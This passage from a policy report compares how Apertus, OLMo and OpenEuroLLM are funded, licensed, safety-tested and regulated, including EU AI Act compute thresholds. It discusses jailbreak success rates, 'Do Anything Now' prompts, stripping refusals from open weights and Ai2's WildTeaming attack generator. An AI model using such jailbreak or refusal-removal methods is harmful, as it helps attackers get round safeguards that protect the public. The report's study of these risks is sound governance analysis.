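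Outsiders cannot check the manual tests in the same way. The team keeps the criteria private because a detailed list of what counts as useful help for an attacker would itself help attackers. It offers the full review report on request but does not state who may have it or on what terms. The team could perhaps publish how severe a finding must be to block a release while keeping the actual prompts secret. The technical report gives the criterion as a single "high-likelihood, high-impact risk" but does not define "high-likelihood" or "high-impact".

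### Who takes the decision

After the manual evaluation, the safety and security lead makes a recommendation. This recommendation and the full evaluation report inform the decision on whether to release the model. Xu and colleagues don't name the person or body that makes this decision, whether in their sections on safety and release, the appendix on manual tests, or the list of contributors.

The list names three project leaders, Imanol Schlag of ETH Zurich and Martin Jaggi and Antoine Bosselut of EPFL, and an eleven-person group for evaluations and safety. It doesn't identify anyone as the safety and security lead. EPFL's *Apertus*, a statement on the first release, describes Jaggi as a member of the Steering Committee of the Swiss AI Initiative, the wider programme to which Apertus belongs. The release decision could rest with the project leaders, that committee or the management of the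 two universities.

The technical report describes the evaluation in two ways. The main text calls it "blocking", which suggests that a failed test stops the release. In the appendix, the lead recommends and somebody else decides, which suggests that the lead could be overruled. The two descriptions may be compatible if everyone expects a negative recommendation to be final, but no published rule makes it final. The accounts of the tests mention no candidate that failed, so the question has not come up in public.

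A month before the release, about 50 engineers and experts from 15 outside organisations tested whether the models were ready to use. One of the organisations, OnPrem.ai, found that a faulty setting let the larger model make up a software tool's output instead of calling the tool, a mistake that internal tests had apparently missed. The company later confirmed that the fix worked. However, these organisations were checking how well the models ran, and the public could not read about the safety procedure until October, about three months after the weights were released.

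### Limited ability as the main defence

Discussing the HarmBench results, Xu and colleagues describe the main defence against malicious misuse as "capability limitations, rather than alignment". On their account, Apertus is fairly safe to publish mainly because it isn't good enough at dangerous tasks, and less because it refuses them.

The evidence supports them. Jailbreaks work nearly a third of the time on the small model, and even with the refusals removed entirely, the testers did not get usable weapons instructions. Limited ability also protects better than refusal in one respect, because removing a refusal takes a user far less effort than teaching a model something it doesn't know.

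This protection is temporary, though, because the developers are working to remove the model's limits. CSCS promises increasingly capable versions over the coming years, and a member of the project spoke of two releases a year in an interview with the Swiss IT company ti&m. Some improvements will directly affect the safety findings. Orange Cyberdefense thought Apertus unsuited to automated attacks partly because its output was poorly structured. The larger model's score on a test of calling software tools has already risen from 58.0 to 70.1 between versions, and one of the developers' first targets for the next version is to combine tool use with step-by-step reasoning. Attackers need these abilities, but so do legitimate users, such as a local council that wants to automate its paperwork.

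Users can also make a published model more capable by training it further. The team's tests with refusals removed show what Apertus can do as trained, but Xu and colleagues don't describe testing a version with extra training in a hazardous field. Full openness makes such training easier because the data and recipes come with the weights.

A good reply to all this is that Apertus trails other open models and so adds little marginal risk. Schlag said in the July announcement that the project "is not about competing with frontier models". Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, found that weaknesses on key tasks still limited the model's competitiveness. As long as stronger open-weight models are free to download, an attacker has little reason to choose Apertus. The team repeatedly relies on such comparisons, measuring its weapons results against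 a quick web search and its cyber, abuse and health results against other open models.

The weakness of this kind of comparison is that a later Apertus can be more dangerous and still pass if companies have published more dangerous models in the meantime. The comparison also works less well in languages that other models handle badly, where Apertus might be the best tool available for both good and bad purposes.

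A future version may fail the manual evaluation because it contains hazardous scientific knowledge. More safety training wouldn't fix this, since users could undo it. The institutions would have to withhold the weights, offer the model only through a hosted service, or train it again without the hazardous data. Their current measures for training data cover website owners' opt-outs, paywalled sources, personal data, toxic text and verbatim memorisation, but Xu and colleagues don't list hazardous science among them. Training again would also be expensive, because the institutions do the manual evaluation after they have used the computing time.

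### An open licence with a separate use policy

The institutions release the weights under Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use and redistribute them for any purpose. The Swiss team put its rules in a separate acceptable-use policy and a gate on the download page, rather than in the licence, where BLOOM's restrictions were.

Users must complete a form on Hugging Face to access the model. According to Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, the model's information page, they must click to confirm that they have read and agreed to both the licence and the policy, and share an email address and username. This gives the institutions a record of who agreed to what and a way to contact people who have downloaded the model, but it doesn't establish who those people are or what they intend to do.

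In *Apertus*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum, contributors quoted two clauses from the policy for version 1.0. The first makes users responsible under data protection law for any personal data they process, and strongly advises them to download a filter every six months that removes details people have asked the developers to delete. This could help someone whose address the model has learned. The second requires users to "indemnify, defend, and hold harmless" the two universities against other people's claims arising from their use of the model. This indemnity protects the universities, and would deter misuse only by people with enough money to worry about being sued.

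One contributor to the forum argued that a person who accepts the policy and downloads Apertus through the gate may then republish the unmodified weights under Apache 2.0. By this argument, people who download that copy would have to comply only with Apache 2.0. No court has ruled on this, but the argument is consistent with Apache 2.0, which doesn't require a redistributor to pass on a separate use policy.

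Apertus differs most clearly from BLOOM when a copy appears on another site without any restrictions. BigScience's participants could argue that the copy breached their licence and ask the host to remove it. The Swiss institutions could not claim such a breach if the host had kept the Apache licence and notices. They might have a claim against the person who first accepted the policy, if they could identify that person and the policy forbade what that person did. In practice they may not have given up much, because BLOOM-style restrictions often disappear from applications built on the models. In return, people can combine Apertus with ordinary open-source software without legal difficulty.

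Ibrahim reported more than four million downloads in the first year. One developer has published *Apertus 1.5 8B*, a version that omits the image and sound features and works with more software. Its page asks users to accept the terms, as the original does, and then grants access automatically. The developer chose to keep this requirement, but others who republish the model can omit it.

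## OLMo: a nonprofit laboratory with a US National Science Foundation award

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) is a nonprofit research laboratory in Seattle that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started in 2014. It has historically relied on money from his estate, according to the technology news site GeekWire. Its best-known work is OLMo, a family of fully open language models. OLMo was a charity's project for about two years before it gained a large government funder, whereas BLOOM and Apertus used public supercomputers from the start.

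### The award

The National Science Foundation (NSF) is the US government's main supporter of basic research outside medicine. In August 2025, NSF announced that it would contribute $75 million to an Ai2 project and that the chipmaker NVIDIA would add $77 million. Ai2 (2025) reports the same two figures, and Wells reports the same total of $152 million in *NVIDIA, National Science Foundation Support Ai2 Development of Open AI Models*. GeekWire describes the total as funding and infrastructure, so part of it may be equipment rather than cash.

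The project is called Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI). Over five years, Ai2 is to build open models that can work with images, graphs and tables as well as text, and keep them up to date with recent scientific publications. Universities are also taking part, including the University of New Hampshire, which has a sub-award of more than $500,000, partly to gather feedback from scientists who use the models.

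NSF is committing its share gradually. The award record, NSF's *Research Infrastructure*, lists an estimated total of $75 million, but a copy from June 2026 shows that only $18.1 million had been legally committed. The award is a cooperative agreement, which resembles a grant except that the agency expects to stay substantially involved in the work. NSF's *Governing Cooperative Agreement* records a second agreement for the same project and period, worth one dollar, which probably contains the overall terms.

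By December 2026 the project was about sixteen months into its term. The news on its web page, Ai2's *NSF OMAI*, includes MolmoPoint, from March 2026. On 30 November Ai2 released Olmicro, a set of five small models for studying how language models learn and the first of four releases that week. The next day it released DR Tulu 2, which Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* describes as a 4-billion-parameter agent for in-depth research.

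### What NSF asks for

NSF (2023) had invited proposals two years earlier, in a solicitation for research infrastructure costing from $20 million to just under $100 million. Infrastructure could mean software as well as buildings and instruments, so a team planning a language model had to follow the same rules as one planning an observatory. Applicants have to train students, control costs and, unless they get a waiver, use American iron and steel. They must also identify and mitigate foreseeable risks, but NSF lists this duty alongside scope, schedule and budget. Federal law also requires NSF to consider effects on historic properties and endangered species. The solicitation's summary, programme description and eligibility rules don't mention misuse of what a project releases.

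HigherGov, a site that collects government award records, reproduces the full text of the award's abstract on its page *Research infrastructure*. The abstract emphasises reproducibility, transparency, open data and evaluations that are "open and evolving", but does not mention misuse, safety or tests for dangerous abilities. Openness is a large part of what NSF is paying for, so if Ai2 decided that a model was too dangerous to publish, it might have to explain to NSF why it was not delivering what it had promised.

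NSF's general conditions also apply. According to the programme's web page, *Mid-scale Research Infrastructure-2 (Mid-scale RI-2)*, awards made since October 2024 come under a standard set of conditions dated 1 October 2024. NSF's standing policies cover research misconduct, research security, hazardous life-science work and data sharing. Misconduct means fabricating, falsifying or plagiarising research, so honestly publishing a dangerous model does not count. The security rules mainly concern researchers' foreign ties, the life-science rules follow separate federal policies on hazardous biology, and the duty to share data, if anything, favours release.

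Misuse of a released model is not one of those four subjects. The agreement between NSF and Ai2 may contain a more specific duty, but the public award records list its amounts and dates, not its terms.

### Licences sorted by risk

Ai2 had experimented with its own rules before the award. In 2022 one of its researchers, Alvaro Herrasti, pitched a "software license for the common good" at an internal hackathon, GeekWire reported. The idea became the ImpACT licences, which covered models and datasets.

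Ai2 rated each item as low, medium or high risk, and each rating had its own licence. Anyone could use an item and make new versions of it for internal purposes. People could share a low-risk item and their own versions of it, only their own versions of a medium-risk item, and neither for a high-risk item. Like BLOOM's RAIL licence, all three licences listed forbidden uses and required users to pass the list on.

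Ai2's *ImpACT License Low Risk* (2024) is stronger than BLOOM's licence in several respects. It has a single named licensor that could go to court, and it specifies the law of Washington State. After a breach, a user has 30 days to correct it. Ai2 can then end the user's permission and, if the breach was a forbidden use, publish a notice naming the user. The restrictions also cover military weapons and surveillance, and the export clause adds chemical and biological weapons. Neither the restrictions nor the export clause mentions computer attacks.

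Before releasing a modified version, users had to tell Ai2 what it was for, usually on a short form that Ai2 could publish. The form relied on honesty, so to protect people who filled it in, the licence would end for anyone who sued another user over something disclosed there.

Ai2 intended to use these licences for OLMo. In August 2023 it released Dolma, OLMo's training dataset of 3 trillion tokens, as a medium-risk item, so researchers could share models trained on it but could not repost the data. But Ai2 released the first OLMo model in February 2024 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to *AI2's OLMo 7B Is a "Truly Open Source" Large Language Model*. Two months later it moved Dolma to ODC-BY, which lets anyone copy and redistribute the data with attribution.

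Ai2 explained in *Making a switch* (2024) that researchers were using Dolma in ways it had not expected, such as predicting what data closed models had learned from and training multilingual models. Their feedback persuaded Ai2 that such work needed a more flexible licence. Ai2 did not argue that Dolma was less risky than it had thought. It allowed people with old copies to use them under the new terms, so the medium-risk restrictions on Dolma lasted only eight months.

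### Who reviews a release

Ai2 has named several review bodies but said very little about how they work. In 2023, GeekWire reported that an ethics committee of internal and external advisers would give feedback throughout OLMo's development. Ai2's *Open research is the key to unlocking safer AI* (2024) announced a Safety Committee and a Safety Review Board to review the laboratory's research, but did not explain who sits on them, what evidence they see or whether they can stop a release.

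Ai2's *Research principles* begins with "We are open first" and promises complete access to data, code and documentation through permissive licences. On safety, Ai2 writes that there is "no simple safe or unsafe implementation". This is a sensible view of a research problem, but someone still has to decide whether to publish the weights, and the principles give no test for that decision.

Ai2's website also links to its responsible-use guidelines. For a model released under Apache 2.0, these are closer to a request than a condition of use.

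### The safety tests of OLMo 3

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The "Think" versions write out their reasoning before answering, and the "Instruct" versions answer directly. The team ran ten safety benchmarks, using six during development and holding back four, which made it harder to tune the models to those four.

These are some of the results, in per cent, averaged over three runs. Ai2 treats a higher score as safer on every row.

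| Test | OLMo 3 Think 32B | OLMo 3.1 Think 32B | OLMo 3.1 Instruct 32B | Qwen 3 32B | Apertus 70B | K2-V2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks refused | 20.2 | 54.7 | 85.2 | 59.0 | 43.6 | 100.0 |
| HarmBench, safe responses | 73.5 | 89.7 | 96.0 | 67.3 | 84.4 | 99.7 |
| WildJailbreak, harmful requests refused | 25.6 | 71.7 | 60.5 | 12.6 | 50.9 | 99.6 |
| WildJailbreak, harmless requests answered | 99.7 | 92.3 | 98.8 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 5.7 |
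| WMDP, questions answered wrongly | 34.8 | 32.7 | 33.5 | 24.0 | 44.2 | 35.6 |

The first 32-billion-parameter Think model refused only a fifth of "Do Anything Now" prompts, a well-known family of jailbreaks, and Ai2 published it anyway. Ai2 then extended the final stage of training to make OLMo 3.1 Think, which refused more than half. The safety appendix sets no minimum score for release.

K2-V2, another fully open model, has almost perfect scores in the first three rows of the table. The fourth row shows that it answered only 5.7 per cent of the harmless requests in WildJailbreak, which are worded to resemble attacks. OLMo 3.1 Think answered 92.3 per cent of them, so it gained most of its safety while remaining useful.

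The HarmBench figures aren't comparable with those of the Swiss team, which added jailbreaks to the harmful requests. On WMDP, the two teams' results for Apertus 70B almost match, with 55.8 per cent correct in Ai2's tests and 54.9 per cent in the Swiss report. Unlike the Swiss team, Ai2 counts every wrong answer as a point for safety. It also counts an answer in the wrong format as wrong, so a model that can't follow the format can look safer than a competent one. OLMo 3.1 Think answered about two-thirds of the questions correctly, so it has clearly learned a good deal about the fields WMDP covers.

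OLMo also had some advantage because Ai2 created the WildJailbreak test and the WildGuard classifier, which graded all six development benchmarks, and trained OLMo on related data. The results on StrongReject, one of the four held-out benchmarks, are more convincing because its creators supplied their own grader. OLMo 3.1 Think scored 90.5 on it, compared with 80.8 for its predecessor and 79.3 for Qwen 3 32B.

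Apart from WMDP and a test of bias, the benchmarks mostly measure whether a model refuses or avoids harmful output. All ten test OLMo as trained, so they show little about what a determined attacker could get from it. The Swiss team's manual tests, by contrast, were run with refusals removed.

The newer Olmicro models have 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* reports results on the laboratory's general benchmark suite, which covers multiple-choice questions, reading comprehension, mathematics and coding. A refusal test would not be very informative because these are base models, which have not been trained in how to respond to users. Their small size probably matters more for misuse risk.

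### Safety data and filters

Ai2 gives away much of the material it uses for safety training. WildJailbreak has 262,000 training examples, and Ai2 describes WildGuardMix as 92,000 labelled examples covering 13 categories of risk. WildGuard, a classifier with 7 billion parameters, checks whether a prompt is harmful, whether an answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal. CoCoNot is a dataset for teaching models when not to comply, including when a user asks for information the model cannot provide. PolygloToxicityPrompts contains 425,000 prompts in 17 languages, which is useful because most research on toxicity is in English.

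Ettinger and colleagues list about 2.8 million training examples left after filtering for OLMo 3's Think models, and roughly 90,000 of them come from the WildGuard, WildJailbreak and CoCoNot datasets. That is about 3 per cent, while safety refusals made up less than half a per cent of the examples in the equivalent stage for Apertus.

The filters remove data with unsuitable licences, unfinished answers, endless repetition and text with too many Chinese characters. Ai2 also drops real users' conversations tagged as unsafe, and the stage that includes this step removed 48 per cent of one batch of about 75,000. Ai2 removed personal information and hateful content from Dolma. None of the filters listed for OLMo 3's later training targets hazardous science, and the model would already have acquired most of its knowledge by that stage.

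Some of the safety work is dual-use. WildTeaming, the tool behind WildJailbreak, collects tricks that people have used against chatbots and combines them into new attacks. Ai2 reports that WildTeaming found up to 4.5 times more unique successful attacks than earlier systems. Developers can train their models to resist these attacks, but other people can use the published code to attack models that haven't had this training.

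### Does full openness help safety research?

Ai2 argues for publishing everything because outsiders can't make a model safe without knowing what it has learned and from where. Outsiders can see only a closed model's answers. They can report a jailbreak, but the company may fix that one behaviour and never document how. Ai2 compares such fixes to "band-aids". If the data and intermediate versions are public, a researcher can look for the cause of a fault and test a remedy at the stage where it arose.

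Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (August 2026) describes a study that depended on this access. The doctoral student Glenn Matlin and a co-author traced OLMo's ability to reason about social situations back to the training data that shaped it, and found that writing with a lot of dialogue and interaction between people had an outsized influence. They could not have done this with the weights alone, because they needed to know which documents the model was trained on.

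The study examined social reasoning, not a weapons skill, so it supports the method more than any particular safety measure. The same approach might identify the documents from which a model learns about dangerous pathogens, so that a developer could leave out those documents instead of whole subjects. An attacker could also use a list of those documents to choose material for further training.

Cost limits how many people can test such ideas. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of the 32-billion-parameter Think model at about $2.75 million, based on 56 days on 1,024 chips at $2 per chip-hour. Few university groups could repeat that run with different data. The main training of the smallest Olmicro model takes about a day on eight chips, which would cost less than $400 at the same price, though it uses newer chips that probably cost more. Ai2 has published 1,707 intermediate versions of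 the five models, so others can also start partway through training.

Small models are useful only if they predict what larger ones will do. Ai2 tested this by fitting a trend line to the average scores of the four smaller Olmicro models, and the line predicted the largest model's score to within 0.3 points. A similar forecast of hazardous knowledge would be valuable to a funder because it could come before the expensive run. But Ai2 predicted a general average over a narrow range of sizes, and a specific dangerous ability in a model ten times larger may be much harder to predict.

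The objection to full openness is that it helps everyone equally, including attackers. Ettinger and colleagues promote the ability to intervene at any stage of development, and one possible intervention is to leave out the safety data. This helps attackers only modestly, because removing refusals from the finished weights is easier. But the data and intermediate versions may be the only way for researchers to find out why a safeguard failed. At OLMo's present level of ability, the benefits of openness seem to outweigh the risks, though the balance would be less favourable for a model that led the field in biology or computer attacks.

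### Funder or grantee?

The dates suggest that Ai2 adopted its safety practices on its own initiative. The ethics committee and the ImpACT licences date from 2023, and the review board and most of the safety datasets date from 2024 or earlier. NSF made the OMAI award in August 2025. Ai2 had already dropped its restrictions on Dolma by then, at researchers' request. There is no public sign that a funder was involved when Ai2 adopted or relaxed those restrictions, which were its strictest rules.

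Government partners may have had some influence earlier. In 2024 Ai2 described its review work as closely aligned with its role in NAIRR, an NSF-led programme that gives researchers access to computing and other AI resources. That could mean shared expectations, or it could mean very little. The abstract and the parts of the solicitation discussed above do not require Ai2 to keep the review board, repeat the safety tests or publish their results, so under those documents it could drop all three.

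NSF still has some leverage while the project lasts. As of June it had yet to obligate about $57 million, and a cooperative agreement gives it more reason than an ordinary grant to ask how Ai2 tests its models. NSF's influence looks weaker after 2030, because the programme doesn't accept renewal applications or pay for operation or maintenance once the infrastructure exists. Ai2 would then have to find other money to track misuse of the models it had released.

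## OpenEuroLLM: European Union grants, supercomputer time and the AI Act

OpenEuroLLM is a project by 20 European universities, companies and public bodies to build fully open language models for every official language of the European Union. Unlike OLMo, it has had public money from the start. According to the website of LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, the partners began work on 1 February 2025 with funding from the Digital Europe Programme, which pays to bring digital technology into use.

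ITPro's *European AI alliance looks to take on Silicon Valley* puts the budget at €37.4 million, of which €20.6 million comes from that programme. The partners include about a dozen universities, companies such as Germany's Aleph Alpha Research and France's LightOn, and four supercomputing centres.

The project also receives computing time. In May 2025 it announced 1.5 million chip-hours on the LUMI supercomputer for a year of experiments (OpenEuroLLM, 2025). In December 2025 it won a larger allocation from EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing body. AI Sweden, one of the partners, puts this allocation at 10 million chip-hours, which would be worth $20 million at the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, nearly as much as the programme's cash contribution. The project planned to use the time mainly to prepare its largest models (OpenEuroLLM, 2025).

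The consortium released its first official model, Prelude 9B, on 3 December 2026. According to OpenEuroLLM's announcement, *Prelude 9B*, the team trained it on about 10 trillion tokens using 1,024 chips of the Leonardo supercomputer in Bologna. The team has released the weights, intermediate versions, code, training logs and training data under Apache 2.0, except for the data from the final training phase, which it is still preparing. Prelude is a base model, like Olmicro, and a version trained to answer questions is due within weeks. A separate project page, also called *Prelude 9B*, announces a 32-billion-parameter model.

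### What the grant requires

The Digital Europe Regulation of 2021, the law behind the programme, has a rule specifically for AI projects. The European Commission, the EU's executive, must set ethical requirements in its work programmes, include the relevant ones in its calls or grant agreements, and check compliance where appropriate. It can suspend, reduce or end funding for projects that don't comply. The Commission could use this power to require an evaluation before release, but it doesn't have to, and a work programme could satisfy the rule with requirements on privacy and fairness alone.

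OpenEuroLLM was almost certainly funded through the European Commission's 2024 call for proposals, *Making available a high performing open-source European foundation model for fine-tuning*. The call matches the project in subject and date, though the listing names no winner. As the title shows, the Commission was paying for openness, much as NSF was with OMAI. The listing specifies the standard Digital Europe grant agreement.

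That agreement requires recipients to meet "the highest ethical standards", obey the law and respect EU values. The Commission can send in reviewers and auditors. If it finds a breach, it can cut the grant, and in serious cases end the agreement and reclaim money. If the consortium published a model that its staff knew could guide someone through making a nerve agent, the Commission could plausibly call that a breach of the ethics clause. But the clause doesn't require testing for this ability, so a consortium that never ran the test would be in a safer legal position than one that ran it and published anyway.

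An individual agreement can add duties to the standard text. OpenEuroLLM gives its agreement number, 101195233, but neither the Prelude announcement nor the project page describes the agreement's terms.

Ethics experts can also review a proposal before the Commission signs the grant agreement. For AI projects, Digital Europe's call documents direct them to human oversight, fairness, transparency and social impact. They can ask for further steps, such as an opinion from an ethics committee, which become part of the agreement. The timing limits this review, because reviewers at the proposal stage could only judge a plan, and the partners started work almost two years before Prelude came out.

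A separate security review mainly covers classified information and participants under foreign control. It helps keep sensitive work away from hostile governments, but has little bearing on a model that anyone can download.

### What the supercomputers require

EuroHPC sets a second group of conditions, which do apply to OpenEuroLLM. Its calls for supercomputer access have asked for work with a civilian purpose. Outside reviewers score proposals on excellence, on innovation and impact, and on the quality of the plan, while the computing centres check whether the software will run well on their machines. Users report on their results afterwards.

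A centre can suspend the account of someone who breaks its rules of use, for example by sharing a password or running unapproved work. These rules protect the machine and keep the queue fair, but they don't give the centre an obvious role in deciding whether a trained model is safe to publish.

OpenEuroLLM's partners include Cineca, which runs the Leonardo supercomputer, and the Finnish centre CSC, which runs LUMI. Both therefore have a stake in the release, as CSCS does in Apertus.

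### The civil-use rule and the guidance on misuse

The EU's best-known restriction on the purpose of research applies to Horizon Europe, not to the Digital Europe grant that OpenEuroLLM receives. The Horizon Europe Regulation requires research funded under it to have an "exclusive focus on civil applications", and the Horizon grant agreement repeats the duty. EuroLLM, an older family of models with a similar name, is connected to the rule because its developers credit a Horizon Europe project called UTTER among their funders. Hoeijmakers (2026), in *EuroLLM*, describes EuroLLM as a research collaboration with strong roots in Portugal.

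The rule concerns the aim of the funded work. A team can study machine translation for hospitals even though an army might later use the results, because dual-use technology is acceptable if the project itself is civil. An army that downloads the finished model doesn't put the team in breach. Nor does a criminal, so the rule does little about misuse risk. (CERN, by contrast, has its ban on military work in its founding convention.)

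In its guidance note on the potential misuse of research, the Commission asks applicants whether their materials, methods or knowledge could be used for crime, terrorism or weapons of mass destruction. The note also covers surveillance and profiling that could harm vulnerable groups. Applicants who see a risk should explain how they will reduce it, for example by changing the research design, training staff, tightening security, appointing an independent adviser or publishing only part of the results. Ethics reviewers can make such measures conditions of the grant, and recipients who break them can lose money.

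For an open model, publishing only part of the results could mean withholding the weights or the data, which are often what the funder wanted to make public. The guidance lets reviewers raise this conflict before work starts. But applicants must recognise the danger themselves, and a team of translation specialists may not consider that its model could give dangerous chemistry advice.

The Commission has been trying to loosen the civil-use rule. A white paper in January 2024 set out options for supporting dual-use research, and the Commission's July 2025 proposal for the next Horizon programme (2028–2034) would open it to dual-use work. Supporters argue that the line between civil and military research has become artificial and that Europe pays twice for much of the same research. Some universities worry about secrecy, export controls and their own civil-only statutes. Dropping the rule wouldn't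 remove any test of a model's dangerous abilities, since the rule never included one. It could raise questions about those abilities earlier, because applicants who propose a defence use have to discuss it.

### What the AI Act asks of an open model

The AI Act applies to developers regardless of who funds them. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the current law, shows that the Act also covers developers outside the EU who put a general-purpose model on the EU market. It therefore covers Apertus, whose developers publish documents based on the Act's template. The Act exempts models made solely for scientific research, but OpenEuroLLM would struggle to use that exemption because Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform's *OpenEuroLLM*, an EU description of the project, promises uptake by businesses as well as compliance with the Act.

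Commission guidelines from 2025 generally treat a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10²³ operations to train. Using the same rule of thumb as before, Prelude took about five times that:

6 × (9.095 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.5 × 10²³ operations

The developer of such a model must normally keep technical documentation for regulators, inform companies that build on the model, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training content. The open-source exemption removes the first two duties if the licence is free and open-source and the developer publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. Prelude appears to qualify. The summary is still compulsory, and *Prelude 9B* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the consortium has included it with the model card.

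None of these four duties requires a developer to find out whether someone could do harm with the model. The Act requires this only for models with systemic risk, its term for the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. Developers of these models lose the open-source exemption. They must also evaluate the models, including through deliberate attacks, and must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

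The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, though a developer that doesn't sign must show compliance another way. The chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all general-purpose models, while the safety chapter applies only to those with systemic risk. Signatories to the safety chapter must consider misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, and report to the Commission's AI Office.

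The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the code also requires a developer to divide responsibility for risk among four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring those who manage it, and providing assurance. The people in these roles need enough staff, money, information and computing time. These requirements would fill gaps at both Ai2 and the Swiss institutions, but neither developer's model has reached the threshold at which they apply automatically.

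### Apertus and the 10²⁵ threshold

*Article 51* of the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore systemic risk, once its cumulative training computation exceeds 10²⁵ operations. The larger Apertus model is the closest of the public models discussed so far. Its first version, with 15 trillion tokens, took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The 2 trillion tokens that Xu and colleagues added for version 1.5 took a further:

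6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 0.84 × 10²⁴ operations

The total is about 7.1 × 10²⁴, or 71 per cent of the threshold. The legal figure would be somewhat higher, because the Act also counts computation for later training stages and for generating synthetic data. On this simple count, another 6.8 trillion tokens would take the model over the threshold. If the Swiss team kept training the same model and added 2 trillion tokens for each new version, the fourth would exceed it.

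OpenEuroLLM is much further below the threshold, with Prelude at about one-eighteenth of it. The planned 32-billion-parameter model would have to be trained on about 52 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, more than five times as many as Prelude was.

The law doesn't presume that a model below the threshold poses systemic risk, but the Commission can still designate it as posing one after considering factors such as its abilities, training data and number of users. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk.

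Computation is also a crude measure of danger. According to Epoch AI, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 was trained with less computation than Apertus 1.5 70B, yet it is almost certainly the more capable model. Better data and methods make a model more capable for the same amount of computation. A developer can also train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, or focus on a single hazardous field, and stay far below the threshold.

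The threshold is practical because a developer can calculate whether a model will cross it before training starts, and a regulator doesn't need to agree on a test for every dangerous ability. It works reasonably well as a signal to look more closely at a model. But a funder with little time might be tempted to skip checking any model below the threshold, which would be a poor use of it.

Governments have argued over the threshold, mostly with companies in mind. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on local firms. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still hadn't committed to a revision by April 2026, and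 expected tens of models to pass the existing threshold within months. A higher threshold would exempt some of those models and leave publicly funded ones even further from any legal duty to test.

### Amendments and enforcement in 2026

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus. The regulation is best known for delaying the rules for high-risk AI systems. It does not amend Articles 51 to 55, which contain the duties for general-purpose models and the threshold. The law firm Steptoe's summary, *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, likewise concludes that the regulation doesn't suspend or postpone those duties.

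The Omnibus added one misuse rule that applies regardless of a model's size. It bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A developer can break the ban without intending such output if the output is foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. The law's preamble names open-source release as a factor in deciding what corrective action is reasonable. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the ban took effect on 2 December, the day before Prelude came out. Prelude handles only text, so the ban is unlikely to cover it, but it could cover a publicly funded image generator.

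The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). It can evaluate models, restrict their availability and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). For a university consortium, the limit would normally be €15 million, nearly three-quarters of what Digital Europe is giving OpenEuroLLM.

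The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the Commission can demand access to weights, source code and internal systems, and how it can require a developer to stop logging what the Commission's evaluators do. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it has initial evidence of a breach. For an open-weight model, this power is useful mainly before release.

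The Commission has so far used these powers mainly on large companies. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November it was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for details of recent safety incidents. An open letter in the same issue complains that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, including how much computation they used. Outsiders can check that figure for Prelude using its public training logs. The Commission itself has limited staff for checks, with 36 people in its evaluation unit at the end of July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), so a 9-billion-parameter research model is unlikely to be a high priority.

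### What the developers have tested

OpenEuroLLM has published many results for Prelude, nearly all of which measure its abilities. The benchmarks in the announcement cover subjects such as reading comprehension, general knowledge and grammar, with closer studies of German, Norwegian and Finnish. The consortium warns that the model "has not been instruction-tuned, aligned, or safety-filtered", never refuses a request, and needs further training and safeguards before anyone uses it as a chatbot.

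Neither the announcement nor the project page reports a test of whether Prelude could help with weapons or computer attacks, mentions a filter for hazardous science in the training data, or names whoever approved the release. Refusal tests would make little sense at this stage, but a multiple-choice test such as WMDP works on base models and takes very little computing time compared with a training run on 1,024 chips. It would at least show whether Prelude answers more questions about dangerous biology correctly than other open models of its size.

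OpenEuroLLM's project page offered intermediate versions of the model for download while the team was still finishing it. This is very useful for researchers who study how models learn, but it also means that bad results in a final evaluation could have held back only the last stage of training.

Prelude probably adds very little misuse risk, since anyone could already download similar fully open models, and OpenEuroLLM describes Prelude's English results as broadly competitive with theirs. The question-answering version and the 32-billion-parameter model will be more useful to all users, including those who intend misuse, and the consortium can still test both before publishing them.

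EuroLLM's developers have published a similar record. In the model card for their 9-billion-parameter assistant, they report results on general knowledge, reasoning and translation. They also warn that they have not aligned the model with human preferences, so it may produce harmful or false text. The card does not measure this risk, so a company that wants to use the model in a product has to measure it itself.

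## South Korea, India and the United Kingdom: national programmes that pay for open models

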